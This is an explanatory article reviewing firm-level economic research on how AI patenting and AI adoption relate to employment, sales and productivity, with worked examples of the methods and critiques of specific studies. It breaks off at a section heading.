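# AI patenting, AI use, and changes in employment and wages across firms

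## How economists measure AI in firms and trace its link to jobs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do using their judgement, such as reading a scan, forecasting demand, or writing text and code. To study its effect on employment, some economists score occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do, and others track regions or whole countries. A third group follows individual firms over several years to see whether those that patent or use AI go on to employ more or fewer people, and whether they pay them differently.

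Four findings recur in this research. Firms that patent AI add jobs, and firms that use AI grow. Firms that use generative AI, which produces text, code or images and has been in wide business use since late 2022, hire fewer people. Little has changed at most firms.

Some of this disagreement is probably real, but part of it comes from how researchers detect AI in a firm. In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina (2026) argues that data on inventing AI and data on using it measure different things, and so can lead to different conclusions.

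### Why theory does not settle the sign

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a range of tasks, each done by either labour or capital (machines and software). Automation moves tasks from labour to capital, which they call the displacement effect. It also lowers costs and raises output, which increases demand for labour in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). Some technologies also create new tasks that people do better than machines, which brings labour back into production. New tasks are hard to foresee, and del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, knew of no academic work that systematically tries to predict new occupations.

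Automation can raise or lower total pay, which equals value added (sales minus bought-in materials and services) times the labour share, the part of value added that goes to workers. Suppose value added is 100 and the labour share is 60%, so workers receive 60. If automation cuts the labour share to 54%, value added must rise to about 111 to keep total pay at 60. If value added rises to 120, total pay increases to about 65, but if it rises only to 105, total pay falls to about 57. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo worry less about brilliant technologies than about "so-so" ones, which replace people without saving much. Their example is automated customer service.

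That framework describes industries and whole economies. Within a single firm, the effect on employment depends largely on whether an innovation changes how the firm produces or what it sells. Harrison, Jaumandreu and colleagues (2005) analyzed this distinction in *Does innovation stimulate employment?* well before the current wave of AI, but their reasoning still applies.

A process innovation, or new way of producing, usually reduces the labour needed per unit, so employment falls if output stays constant. But lower costs also allow the firm to cut its price and sell more. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity sold that goes with a one percent change in price. Suppose labour makes up half of a firm's costs and a new process cuts the labour per unit by 10%. Unit costs fall by 5%, and so does the price if competition is strong. The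 firm must then sell 11% more units to keep its whole workforce busy, which requires an elasticity of just over 2. If managers keep the saving as profit, or unions win it as higher wages, the price does not fall and employment does.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI competes with people for positions. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the demand elasticity is 1.5 but by only 0.3 points when it is 8, even though AI ends up doing about a third of the work in both cases.

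A product innovation is something new to sell. It tends to add jobs because it brings in demand, though it can also eat into sales of the firm's older products. Harrison and colleagues write a firm's employment growth as approximately

growth in output of old products − efficiency gain in making them + β × output of new products,

where the output of new products is a percentage of the firm's initial output, and β is the labour that a unit of new product needs relative to a unit of the old. Take a firm whose old output shrinks by 3%, whose efficiency rises by 4%, and whose new products add 12%. If new and old products need the same labour (β = 1), employment grows by 5%. If the new ones need half as much, employment falls by 1%.

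AI can enter any term of this equation. A bank that uses AI to check loan documents has a new process, while the company that sold it the software has a new product. The same AI may well add jobs at the seller and remove them at the buyer, so a study of firms that invent AI and a study of firms that use it can reach different results and both be right.

Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviewed 44 recent firm-level studies and found that 35 examine the use of AI and nine its invention. Only four record what the AI is for, so most estimates blend cost-cutting uses with sales-raising ones. Castellacci also finds some cases hard to class as either adoption or innovation. In 2025, for example, the consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and applied it to 200,000 pages of its own records of past software migrations. KPMG built no new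 model, and its competitors can buy the same assistant but not KPMG's records.

### What each measure catches and misses

AI patents are those that researchers class as AI-related by their keywords, their technology class or a text classifier. Patents are public, list dates and owners, and go back decades, so they are convenient for following firms over time. A company may file for the same invention in several countries, so researchers often count all those filings as one patent family. The number of AI patents depends heavily on the classification rule. Castellacci cites a comparison of four rules that label from 3% to 17% of US patents as AI.

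The larger problem is that patents identify firms that develop AI, which may not be the firms that use it. An insurer that buys AI for every claims office but patents none of its own never appears in the patent data, while a chip designer may hold hundreds of AI patents on products that only its customers run. Park and Shin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robots*, draw on earlier work by Song and Cho to note that Korean firms' AI patents are closely associated with developing AI, but not necessarily with using it in production.

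Official surveys measure AI use by asking firms directly. The main US source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks on a nationally representative sample. Until October 2025, the Bureau asked only whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out other uses. It now asks about "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that among European firms that use AI, only about 21% use it in production, against 35% in marketing and sales, which gives an idea of how much the old question missed.

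*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that the new question raised measured AI use by 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing. Anyone comparing sectors before and after the change could therefore mistake the effect of the wording for a surge in AI use among manufacturers.

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how much a firm uses AI, since a firm that has rebuilt a department around it and a firm that has only tried a chatbot can both say yes. The Census Bureau draws a new sample each year, so any one firm answers only four or five times, which is too few to show much change in its workforce. The Korean survey that Park and Shin use is better suited to tracking such changes because it covers firms with at least 50 regular employees every year and has included questions on AI since 2017.

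Other researchers question senior executives, as Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) did in *Firm Data on AI*. Executives may have a clearer view of what their firm has adopted, but Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

Job advertisements and staff skills let economists measure AI in firms without relying on survey answers. Babina, Fedyk, He and colleagues (2024) combined job histories for 535 million people with 180 million job vacancies. The job histories show how many AI specialists a firm already has, and the vacancies show how many it is trying to hire. This works well for firms that build AI or adapt it heavily, but it misses firms that buy a subscription for existing staff. The measure also overlaps with employment growth, the outcome being studied, because an expanding firm posts more advertisements of every kind, including ones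 that mention AI.

Spending data come from companies such as Ramp, which manages business expenses and can see which of its customers pay for AI services and the month they started paying. These start dates are valuable, but Goldschlag (2026) warns in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that one such company's customers do not represent businesses in general. Payment records also leave out free tools, systems a firm builds itself, and AI added to software it already had.

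Software licences are a narrower measure still. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses the adoption of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. A licence identifies both the tool and the kind of worker who uses it, so researchers know which jobs to examine. However, it doesn't capture the firm's other AI use, and a firm without a Copilot licence may be paying for a rival product.

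These methods gave very different results for the same country within a few months of each other. Two of the figures below come from a single survey, reported in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), and the figure based on job advertisements comes from Indeed Hiring Lab.

| What counts as AI use in the US | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with at least one job advertisement mentioning AI | about 5% | late 2025 | Indeed Hiring Lab |
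| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | about 10% | October 2025 | St. Louis Fed |
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 | Bonney and colleagues |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | Bonney and colleagues |
| Ramp's customers using AI | 48% | February 2026 | Goldschlag |
| Executive survey, any AI, weighted by employment | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |

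Much of the spread in estimates of AI use comes from whether they weight firms equally or by employment. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of US firms but provide 56% of employment, by Allen's figures, and they are the heaviest users of AI. The share of firms using AI in the official survey has since risen slightly, to just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, as TechInformed reported from a paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

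If a study of jobs uses a measure that misses some firms using AI, those firms end up in the comparison group, which usually pulls the estimated difference between users and non-users towards zero. A finding of "no effect" is therefore weaker evidence when the measure is crude.

### From a measure to an effect

Take two invented firms, Ash and Birch. Ash starts using AI at the beginning of 2024, and Birch never does. At the end of each year they employ:

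| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,320 |
| Birch | 500 | 500 | 550 |

In 2025, Ash, the AI user, had more than twice the staff of the non-user, but it was already twice as big in 2021, so the gap is not evidence about AI. Researchers can make a better comparison with a firm panel, which follows the same firms over several periods. A panel lets them include fixed effects, which are controls that remove every lasting difference between firms, such as location or a long-standing advantage in size. They can then compare each firm with itself over time. Ash, for example, grew by 20% from 2023 to 2025.

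Birch, however, grew by 10% over the same two years without any AI, perhaps because business was good everywhere. Subtracting Birch's 10% growth from Ash's 20% leaves 10 percentage points, which is the difference-in-differences estimate of AI's effect.

The subtraction measures AI's effect only if Ash would have grown like Birch without adopting AI. The usual check is to compare the firms' pre-trends, the paths their employment followed before Ash adopted AI. The check fails here because Ash grew by 10% between 2021 and 2023, before it used any AI, while Birch did not grow. If that 10-point gap in growth continued after adoption, AI added nothing to Ash's employment.

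This is one form of selection, in which firms that adopt AI already differ from those that don't. Expanding firms have the money and the reason to try new software, which makes AI look good for jobs. Selection can also make AI look bad for jobs, as when a struggling firm buys AI to cut costs but would have shed staff regardless. A clean pre-trend helps but does not rule out selection. Even if Ash and Birch had grown at the same rate until 2023, Ash might have bought its AI because it had just won a large contract, and the contract would explain the hiring.

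An instrumental variable avoids this problem by shifting a firm's AI adoption without affecting its employment in any other way. Suppose a software vendor holds a lottery among 200 firms and offers a discount to 100 of them. Sixty of the winners adopt AI, compared with 20 of the losers. Employment then grows by an average of 12% among the winners and 10% among the losers. Chance decided who won, so the 2-point gap cannot reflect which firms were already growing. But the lottery changed the behaviour of only 40 firms in 100, so the effect per adopting firm is 2 divided by 0.4, or 5 points.

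Real instruments are rarely as reliable as a lottery. The method would fail if the discount left winners with spare cash for hiring, and no statistical test can fully rule that out. The estimate also applies only to firms that adopted AI because of the discount.

Researchers can also compare workers within a firm. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* suggests comparing junior and experienced engineers in the same role at the same company. This removes the effect of anything that changes the firm's demand for all its engineers equally, such as a general increase in software work. The result is relative, so it can show junior engineers losing ground to experienced ones even when the firm is hiring more of both.

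Many studies measure employment in natural logarithms and report changes in log points, each a hundredth of a log unit. A log point is close to one percent for small changes, but the gap widens for larger ones. The exact proportional change is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the change in log units, minus one. A fall of 16 log points gives *e*^(−0.16) − 1 = −0.148, or a drop of about 15%, and a fall of 50 log points gives a drop of about 39%.

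Studies of patents tend to report an elasticity, the percentage change in employment associated with a 1% change in AI patents. An elasticity can look tiny, but the number of jobs it implies depends on how many patents and workers a firm starts with. If the elasticity were 0.03, for example, 10% more AI patent families would go with 0.3% more jobs. For a firm with ten families and 1,000 workers, that is one more family and three more jobs.

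## The case that firms patenting AI add jobs

A company that invents an AI product needs engineers, salespeople and support staff to sell it. In *Drivers of employment dynamics of AI innovators*, Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024) argue that research on AI and jobs has concentrated on firms that buy the technology and neglected those that invent it.

They accept that a new product may not add jobs, since it may only take sales from the firm's older ones. They expect new demand for AI products to outweigh that loss, because the products are new and almost every industry can use them. They also expect most of the gains to go to the companies that lead the field.

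Patent data may favour this argument because they record new products better than new processes. Firms can often keep a new production method secret, which is much harder with a product on sale. A sample of firms that patent AI therefore leans towards product innovation, which theory links with hiring. Finding that these firms add jobs is weak evidence about how jobs change when firms use AI to cut costs.

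Four research teams have tested the argument, and all found higher employment at firms that patent AI or build on AI patents. Their estimates range from about 1% more jobs over five years to about 30%. It is unclear how much of this is due to AI, since firms that patent other things tend to grow too.

### Which patents count as AI

Researchers have no agreed definition of AI, so each team made its own. Damioli and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of patents from more than 90 patent offices for 50 terms, such as "machine learn", "neural network" and "speech recognition". This method is easy to repeat and works across countries, but the list is broad. It includes "virtual reality", "smart glasses", "internet of things" and any word beginning with "robot", so a patent for a purely mechanical robotic gripper could qualify. It also includes "neuro-linguistic programming", a psychotherapy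 technique.

A team working with US Census records instead trained a text classifier to identify AI patents. Alderucci, Branstetter and colleagues presented a first draft of *Quantifying the Impact of AI on Productivity and Labor Demand* in 2020, and Alderucci, Baviskar and colleagues extended it in a later draft with the same title. They began with 330 patents that people had identified as AI. They trained a simple model, checked its choices by hand and retrained it, until they had 1,000 AI patents and 1,000 others. They then trained seven different models on these examples and combined their outputs. The combined classifier scored 0.886 out of 1 on test patents, on a measure that balances the share of flagged patents that are AI against the share of AI patents the classifier finds.

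The classifier covers a patent's full description and legal claims, which helps it identify AI patents that avoid the usual vocabulary. A patent may describe a model trained on data without naming the type of model, because naming it would narrow the legal protection, and a keyword search would miss that patent. The team also tried to exclude pure hardware. They criticized an earlier version of the keyword list that Damioli and colleagues use, because it counted the physical parts of robots as well as their control systems.

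Morse and Nain (2026), in *AI-Absorbing Innovation*, looked for AI knowledge used in other kinds of inventions. They identified AI patents by technology class, then counted the patents outside information technology (IT) that cite them. Their example is a 2021 patent on a device for microsurgery, which processes images of the operation in real time and builds on earlier patents in facial recognition. The device's maker has used AI knowledge in a new product, but a search for AI patents by class could easily miss the device's patent.

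The rules produce very different counts of US patents:

| Rule | Patents | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Two technology classes plus a few keywords in titles (earlier work that Alderucci and colleagues cite) | 13,615 | 1990–2014 |
| Text classifier, strict threshold (Alderucci and colleagues) | 52,896 | 1990–2018 |
| Text classifier, looser threshold (Alderucci and colleagues) | 146,952 | 1990–2018 |
| Patents outside IT that cite an AI patent (Morse and Nain) | 300,865 | 1979–2024 |

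Even two trained classifiers can disagree about which patents count as AI. The US Patent and Trademark Office's own classifier flags about 290,000 patents, but only about 46,000 of them are among the 52,896 that pass the strict threshold of Alderucci and colleagues.

### American firms after their first AI patent

Alderucci and colleagues linked the owners of AI patents to the Census Bureau's detailed records on American employers, which include private companies that publish no accounts. They paired each patent owner with similar firms that had no AI patents, then compared the firms' employment from two years before the owner's first AI patent application to five years after.

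In the 2020 draft, Alderucci and colleagues used data from 1997 to 2016 and matched 96% of the AI patenters to other firms by age, industry, size and whether they had more than one site. Five years after the patent application, employment at the AI patenters was about 25% higher than at the matched firms, and revenue was about 40% higher. The draft's headline result describes the employment difference as "25% faster employment growth", which could be misread as growth of 5% a year instead of 4%.

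Their regression gives a coefficient of 0.133, which they describe as a 13.3% gain in employment for each additional year. That can't be right if the 25% figure is, since five years of such gains would nearly double a firm's workforce. The coefficient is more likely the average gap over all the years after the application, which is how the later draft presents a very similar number.

For that later draft, Alderucci and colleagues extended the data to 2018 and linked patents to many more small firms. AI patenters averaged 657 workers, compared with 18,200 in the 2020 draft. The team also added the firm's main state and its employment over the previous three years to the matching criteria, and found a unique partner for 87% of the AI patenters. The average gap after the first application was 13.8 log points, or about 15%. It's mildly reassuring that such a different sample gave nearly the same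 result.

Each year-by-year estimate below is the gap, in log points, between AI patenters and their matched firms, relative to the gap in the year of the application.

| Years from application | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0 | 15.7 | 22.4 | 23.3 | 24.5 | 27.4 |
| Revenue per worker | −16.2 | −12.8 | 0 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

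By the fifth year, the employment gap between AI patenters and their partners is 27.4 log points, or about 32%. Employment at the AI patenters was not growing faster than at their partners before they applied, which is consistent with an effect of patenting. However, this is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the researchers chose the partners partly for their similar employment in those years.

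Two features of the table make it a serious possibility that the patent accompanied an expansion that had other causes. First, more than half of the employment gain arrives within one year of the application, and a new product would have to sell very quickly to support 17% more staff by then. Second, Alderucci and colleagues report a 16.4% gain in revenue per worker after the first AI patent, but nearly all of it had happened by the year the firm applied. This order of events fits a company whose sales rose quickly, and which then hired people and filed patents, at least as well as it fits a company that grew because of its AI.

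The team writes that it would be "premature" to treat the results as strong evidence of a causal effect. In the 2020 draft, they note that a firm may be automating or making other large investments at the same time. They also could not match firms on how innovative they were, so they compared firms that invented AI with firms that may have invented nothing. The gap between the two groups therefore includes whatever growth usually goes with inventing.

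They repeated the analysis with different definitions of an AI patent. Loosening the threshold or switching to the Patent Office's classifier changed the number of patents severalfold, but the employment estimate stayed between 11.8 and 13.8 log points. For first patents that the Patent Office's classifier flagged but the team's own strict classifier rejected, the estimate was 9.7 log points. That is about 70% of the estimate for first patents that the strict classifier accepted, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The similar estimates could mean that the result is robust to the definition of AI, but they are also roughly what we'd see if patenting mattered and AI didn't.

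### How many jobs go with one more patent

Damioli and colleagues studied how employment changes with the number of AI patents a firm files. They combined worldwide patent records with company accounts to get 28,840 yearly observations of 4,184 firms from 2000 to 2016. About 61% of the firms are in Asia, mostly in South Korea, and only 6% are in the United States, because the source of company accounts covers American firms poorly. On average, the firms file 0.3 AI patent families a year and 32 other patent families, and in 86% of the yearly observations a firm files no AI families.

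They estimate a labour demand equation, which relates the number of workers a firm employs to its sales, its wages and its technology. For a given firm in year *t*:

ln L(t) = α ln L(t−1) + β₁ ln Y(t) + β₂ ln W(t) + β₃ I(t) + γ ln(1 + A(t)) + δ ln(1 + N(t)) + μ + ε(t)

L is the number of employees, Y is sales, W is labour cost per employee, and I is the growth of fixed assets such as buildings and machines. A is the number of AI patent families and N is the number of other patent families. The equation adds one to each of these two counts before taking logarithms because the logarithm of zero is undefined. μ stands for the firm's permanent characteristics, and ε for unexpected changes that year.

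The equation includes last year's employment because firms adjust slowly. Hiring takes time and dismissals are costly, so a firm that wants more staff may add only some of them within a year. Including last year's employment makes the equation "dynamic" but also hard to estimate. A firm's permanent traits, μ, affect its employment in both years. Ordinary regression wrongly attributes some of the traits' effect to last year's employment, so its estimate of α is too high. Fixed effects remove the traits by subtracting each firm's average, but that average includes the surprises of every year, which makes the estimate too low.

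Damioli and colleagues use an estimator called system GMM (generalized method of moments), which combines two versions of the equation. In one, they look at changes from year to year, so that μ drops out, and use the firm's employment, patents, wages and investment from two or three years earlier as instrumental variables. In the other, they keep the levels and use earlier changes as the instruments. The idea is that a firm's decisions three years ago cannot be a response to a surprise this year. The three methods give these coefficients:

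| | Ordinary regression | Fixed effects | System GMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's employment (α) | 0.824 | 0.434 | 0.447 |
| AI patent families (γ) | −0.001 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Other patent families (δ) | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.022 |

The system GMM estimate of α falls between the other two, as it should, but only barely. The AI coefficient of 0.023 is statistically significant at the 5% level. The fixed-effects estimate of the AI coefficient is also positive, so the finding does not depend entirely on the more complicated GMM method.

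If a firm with 1,000 workers that has never filed an AI patent family begins to file one a year, the term ln(1 + A) rises from 0 to ln 2, or 0.693. Multiplying this by 0.023 gives 0.016, so the firm has about 1.6% more workers in the first year, or 16 people. In the second year it keeps 0.447 of that gain and adds another 1.6%, for a total of 2.3%. The total eventually settles at 0.016 ÷ (1 − 0.447), or about 2.9%, which is 29 people. If the firm files one AI family and then stops, the gain falls to 0.7% in the second year and soon disappears.

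These estimates hold the firm's sales constant, which is odd when testing this argument, because new products are supposed to create jobs by raising sales. γ therefore excludes jobs created that way. Suppose the AI patent also raised sales by 5%. With the estimate of 0.368 for β₁, employment would rise by a further 1.8% in the first year, more than the direct effect. So 2.9% may well understate the jobs that go with AI patents.

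It also means that γ measures extra workers for the same sales, so the firms patenting AI became slightly more labour-intensive. They might be hiring researchers before they have anything to sell, or their AI products might need more labour than their older ones. Either way, the result isn't direct evidence that firms gained new customers through AI products.

An earlier study produced a larger estimate. In *May AI Revolution Be Labour-Friendly?*, Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) used the same method on 3,510 firms and obtained an AI coefficient of 0.034 and a coefficient of 0.523 on last year's employment. These imply about 5% more jobs in the long run for a firm that goes from no AI patent families to one a year. Adding more automation terms to the keyword list and about 670 firms to the sample cut the implied gain to 2.9%.

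Patents also differ in value, and many are nearly worthless. The authors therefore tried a second measure, the average number of patent offices at which a firm protects each invention. They consider it more reliable because firms pay for wide protection only when an invention is worth it. With this measure, the AI coefficient falls to 0.016 and narrowly misses significance at the 5% level, which they call "rather disappointing". When they split the sample, they found the effect only among service firms and among younger firms.

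They found a similar contrast between firms that specialize in AI and those that don't, which they take as a sign of increasing returns. The AI coefficient is 0.032 in firms where AI makes up more than 5% of patents and 0.016 in the rest. But the estimate for the less specialized firms is so imprecise that the true effects could easily be the same.

The instruments pose a more technical problem. The Hansen test checks whether they are consistent with the assumption that none of them is related to the surprises in ε. In the full sample, the test decisively rejects this assumption, which would normally count against the estimates. Damioli and colleagues reply that the test is known to reject too often in very large samples. When they re-ran it on random subsamples of 10% of the observations, it never rejected the assumption.

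The authors have shown that the problem disappears with less data, which is only partly reassuring because a test on a tenth of the data is also much less able to detect a real problem. The assumption could plausibly fail if a company's long-term expansion plan led it to patent heavily in one year and hire heavily three years later. The authors acknowledge something close to this when they write that firms may decide on output, investment, innovation and employment together, in ways that case studies could capture better than an equation.

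Every firm in the study's sample patented AI at some point, so the study can compare a firm's busier and quieter years of AI patenting, but not AI patenters with firms that never patent AI. It deliberately focuses on suppliers of the technology and warns against applying the result to the whole economy. It says hiring by AI developers is unlikely to make up for jobs lost at the firms that use automation.

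### AI or invention in general?

If AI patents add jobs because they bring new products, patents on batteries or valves should add jobs too. Damioli and colleagues found that non-AI patent families do, with a coefficient of 0.022, almost the same as the 0.023 for AI. With fixed effects, the non-AI coefficient is nearly twice the AI coefficient.

In *How Artificial Intelligence Technology Affects Productivity and Employment*, Yang (2022) followed firms in a single industry, electronics, from 2002 to 2018, and identified AI patents by searching the text of Taiwanese patents for keywords. Here too, AI patents were associated with higher employment and productivity, but so were other patents, to a similar degree.

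Yang's employment result also depends on the measure used. Damioli and colleagues report that it is positive and significant for the level of employment but weakens for employment growth. Large firms patent more of everything, so AI patents can be correlated with high employment even if no firm is growing faster. The weaker growth result doesn't refute Yang, since a one-time increase in employment is hard to detect in yearly growth rates, but it doesn't support the claim that firms patenting AI keep expanding.

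Yang found that AI patenting at the Taiwanese firms was associated with a fall in the share of staff with a college-level education or less. That doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lost a job. If 700 of a firm's 1,000 workers have a college education or less and the firm hires 50 people with higher degrees, the share falls from 70% to about 67%, even though all 700 still work there.

Damioli and colleagues give two reasons to think that firms' other patents don't explain the added jobs. Their equation includes both AI and other patents, so the AI coefficient measures jobs beyond those associated with the firm's other inventions. And when they measure patents by how widely firms protect them, the AI coefficient is close to statistical significance, while the coefficient for other patents is half the size and could well be zero. They conclude that AI drives the overall effect.

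The studies' estimates are not strong enough to show that AI patents have a special link with employment. The first answer establishes that AI patents are linked with employment, as other patents are, but not that their link is stronger. The second relies on the difference between 0.016 and 0.008, and these estimates are so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance. The simplest reading of both studies is that AI patents resemble other patents in their link with employment.

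### When other industries build on AI

Morse and Nain come closest to separating the effect of AI from that of invention in general. For publicly traded US companies from 1979 to 2024, they calculate the share of each firm's new patents each year that cite an AI patent. They control for how many patents the firm has, so they test whether, of two firms with the same number of patents, the one that draws more on AI grows faster.

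They use local projection, running a separate regression for each horizon from one to five years. Each regression relates the change in log employment since the starting year to the AI-citing share in that starting year, comparing firms within the same industry and year. The controls include the firm's earlier employment, its capital stock and the volatility of its shares. The coefficient on the AI-citing share is 0.029 after one year and rises to 0.089 after five.

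Morse and Nain express this in standard deviations, a measure of how much firms typically differ, which for the AI-citing share is 13.2 percentage points. A firm whose share is higher by that much has 0.132 × 0.089 = 1.2% more employment after five years, or about 0.23% a year. For a firm with 1,000 workers, that is 12 more jobs in five years. When they compare only firms that have patented recently, to leave out firms that invent nothing, the figure is almost unchanged at 0.22% a year.

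They also found that output, profits and capital grew faster at firms with a higher AI-citing share, but they found no robust change in productivity or in costs relative to sales. This is what one would expect if these firms were selling more, rather than making the same things with fewer people. It fits the product argument better than the patent-count results of Damioli and colleagues, who hold sales fixed. The AI-citing share also has almost no correlation (about 0.1) with how many AI specialists a firm employs, so hiring AI staff is unlikely to explain the result.

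There are two reasons to be careful about calling this an effect of AI patents. First, Morse and Nain leave out technology companies, so their study doesn't cover most of the firms whose main business is selling AI. Second, they define AI broadly. One of their six technology classes covers digital computers in general, and another covers quantum computing. Some of the firms they describe as adopting AI, especially in the earlier decades, may only have been adopting computers.

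Selection is another concern, because well-run firms may both spot useful AI sooner and grow faster. Morse and Nain tried to address this by comparing firms before and after their first AI-citing patent with firms that never had one, and by allowing for changes that began up to two years before the application. They report a lasting 0.17% rise in employment.

As an instrumental variable, they also used the number of AI patents recently produced by universities and federal laboratories near the firm's inventors. Inventors who work near a strong laboratory are more likely to build on AI, whatever their firm's plans, because ideas spread more easily over short distances. A booming city could raise both AI research and hiring, so they compared only firms based in the same local labour market in the same year. They could do this because about 20% of patents involve inventors who work outside the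 firm's home area.

The instrument predicts the AI-citing share strongly, and the employment estimates remain positive. Among firms that have patented recently, the coefficient is 0.218 after one year and 0.274 after four, though the five-year estimate is no longer significant. (For the full sample, the paper prints identical estimates for employment and for capital, down to the number of observations, so at least one set must be a misprint.)

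These coefficients are roughly three to eight times as large as those without the instrument. If the original estimates were too high because better firms choose AI, a good instrument should have made them smaller. Firms whose inventors learn from nearby laboratories may gain more than others, or citations may be such a noisy measure of AI knowledge that the simpler method understates the effect. But laboratories also train graduates whom firms can hire, and an ambitious firm may choose to put its inventors near a leading university. In either case, the instrument would be related to employment through something other than AI-citing patents, and the larger estimates would be too high. I'd put more weight on the estimate of 12 jobs per 1,000 workers, though selection could account for some of those too.

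## The case that firms using AI grow faster

Most firms that use AI didn't invent it, and it's less obvious why these firms should add jobs. A retailer that buys forecasting software may need fewer people to plan its stock. Economists who expect such firms to grow argue that AI also makes it cheaper to develop products and easier to find buyers, in which case the firms will sell more and need more staff.

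Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, explain how AI could help firms grow faster. Developing a product takes a lot of trial and error, and AI can use past data to predict which trials are worth running. At the drug maker Moderna, for example, AI helped produce the first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine in 65 days. AI can also become part of a product, as it has in some of Caterpillar's construction machinery. And firms can use AI to analyze customers' behaviour and tailor products to people who wouldn't have bought the standard version.

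Firms can also use AI to save labour. Three large American studies suggest that growth has outweighed the labour savings at the firms that invest most in AI, although the latest and most quotable result is the most open to doubt.

### Measuring AI investment by staff skills

Babina and colleagues measure a firm's investment in AI by the share of its staff who work on AI. To identify these people, they scored about 15,000 skills from job advertisements by how often each appears alongside core terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". TensorFlow, a software library for building AI models, scores 0.9 because 90% of the advertisements that ask for it also mention a core term, while Microsoft Office scores 0.003.

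An advertisement counts as AI-related if its skills score more than 0.1 on average. For example, an advertisement that lists TensorFlow, data modelling (0.04), quantitative analysis (0.03) and Microsoft Office averages 0.24, so it counts. Without TensorFlow, it would average 0.02 and would not count.

The researchers then searched résumés for the 67 skills most closely tied to AI. Their main results come from the résumés, but the advertisements give similar results.

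AI staff were rare in this period. Their share of employees at US listed companies rose from 0.04% in 2007 to 0.29% in 2018, or 29 people at a company of 10,000. At the median company the share didn't rise between 2010 and 2018, so the findings depend on a minority of companies that invested heavily.

The main analysis covers 1,052 listed companies outside the technology sector and compares their growth from 2010 to 2018. Companies whose AI share of staff rose by one standard deviation more increased employment by an extra 18.1 log points (about 20%) and sales by an extra 19.5 (about 22%), or a little over 2% a year. These estimates compare companies in the same broad industry and control for their size, age, cash and local labour market in 2010.

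A few dozen specialists are unlikely to produce that much growth by themselves. Babina and colleagues warn against treating the estimate as the return on hiring AI staff, because a company also has to spend on developing and making the new products.

The growth was also concentrated in larger companies. In the largest third of companies, employment rose by 18.2 log points for the same increase in AI staff, and in the middle third by 15.7. In the smallest third, the estimate is −2.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest that large companies benefit more because they have more data. Even the smallest companies in the sample are publicly traded, so the study provides very little evidence about typical small businesses.

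### Did the investment come before the growth?

To test for selection, Babina and colleagues checked whether growth came before or after companies added AI staff. Companies that increased their AI staff in a given year had not been growing unusually fast in the two years before. Their sales and employment pulled ahead two to three years afterwards. The results also held when they controlled for each company's growth from 2000 to 2008 and for its investment in robots, other information technology and ordinary data analysis.

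They used the universities that companies had hired from in the past as an instrumental variable. AI specialists were scarce in the 2010s, and universities with strong AI research trained more of them. A company that employed many of a university's science and engineering graduates in 2010 could more easily recruit AI graduates from that university. Commercial interest in AI only became widespread around 2012, so few companies outside technology would have built these ties with AI in mind. Companies with stronger ties to universities with strong AI research weren't growing faster before 2010.

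Good universities supply more than AI skills, so the researchers controlled for a company's ties to universities that are strong in computer science or rank in the national top ten. With their full set of controls, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI staff raises employment by 33 log points and sales by 32.

These estimates support a causal reading, but they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for employment runs from about 1 to 65 log points, and the point estimate ranges from 33 to 71 depending on the controls. The instrument therefore provides better evidence that AI investment raised employment than of the size of the increase.

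Acquisitions could also account for some of the employment growth at firms that invest in AI. When one company buys another, the acquired AI specialists appear in the résumé data as the buyer's staff, and the buyer's total employment rises too. AI investment and growth would then go together even if nobody had created a job. Job advertisements don't include acquired staff but give similar results, so acquisitions are unlikely to explain the whole finding.

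### More products, but little sign of higher productivity

To test whether AI helps companies grow through new products, Babina and colleagues looked at trademarks, which companies register when a product is ready to sell, and at patents that mainly protect products. They compared these with patents on production processes and with measures of cost and productivity. The table shows the change in each measure from 2010 to 2018 associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the AI share of staff.

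| Outcome | Change (log points) | Distinguishable from zero at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Trademarks | 13.4 | No, but close |
| Product patents | 23.9 | Yes |
| Process patents | 1.4 | No |
| Operating expenses | 19.1 | Yes |
| Sales per worker | 1.3 | No |
| Total factor productivity | −0.3 | No |

Total factor productivity, the output a company gets from a given amount of labour and capital, didn't rise measurably, and costs grew about as fast as sales. Companies that invested in AI apparently did more business at the same efficiency, which fits the product explanation much better than the idea that they automated existing work.

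The evidence from products is less clear than the evidence from patents. Companies that invested more in AI made larger changes to the product descriptions in their annual reports, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after the researchers added controls.

Flat productivity also explains why employment rose so much. When sales per worker stay the same, 20% more sales require 20% more workers. If AI had raised sales per worker by 10%, the same sales growth would have required only about 9% more workers. So the result applies to a period when companies mostly used AI to expand, and it could weaken or reverse as AI takes over more of the work.

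### Fewer people for exposed tasks, more growth at the firm

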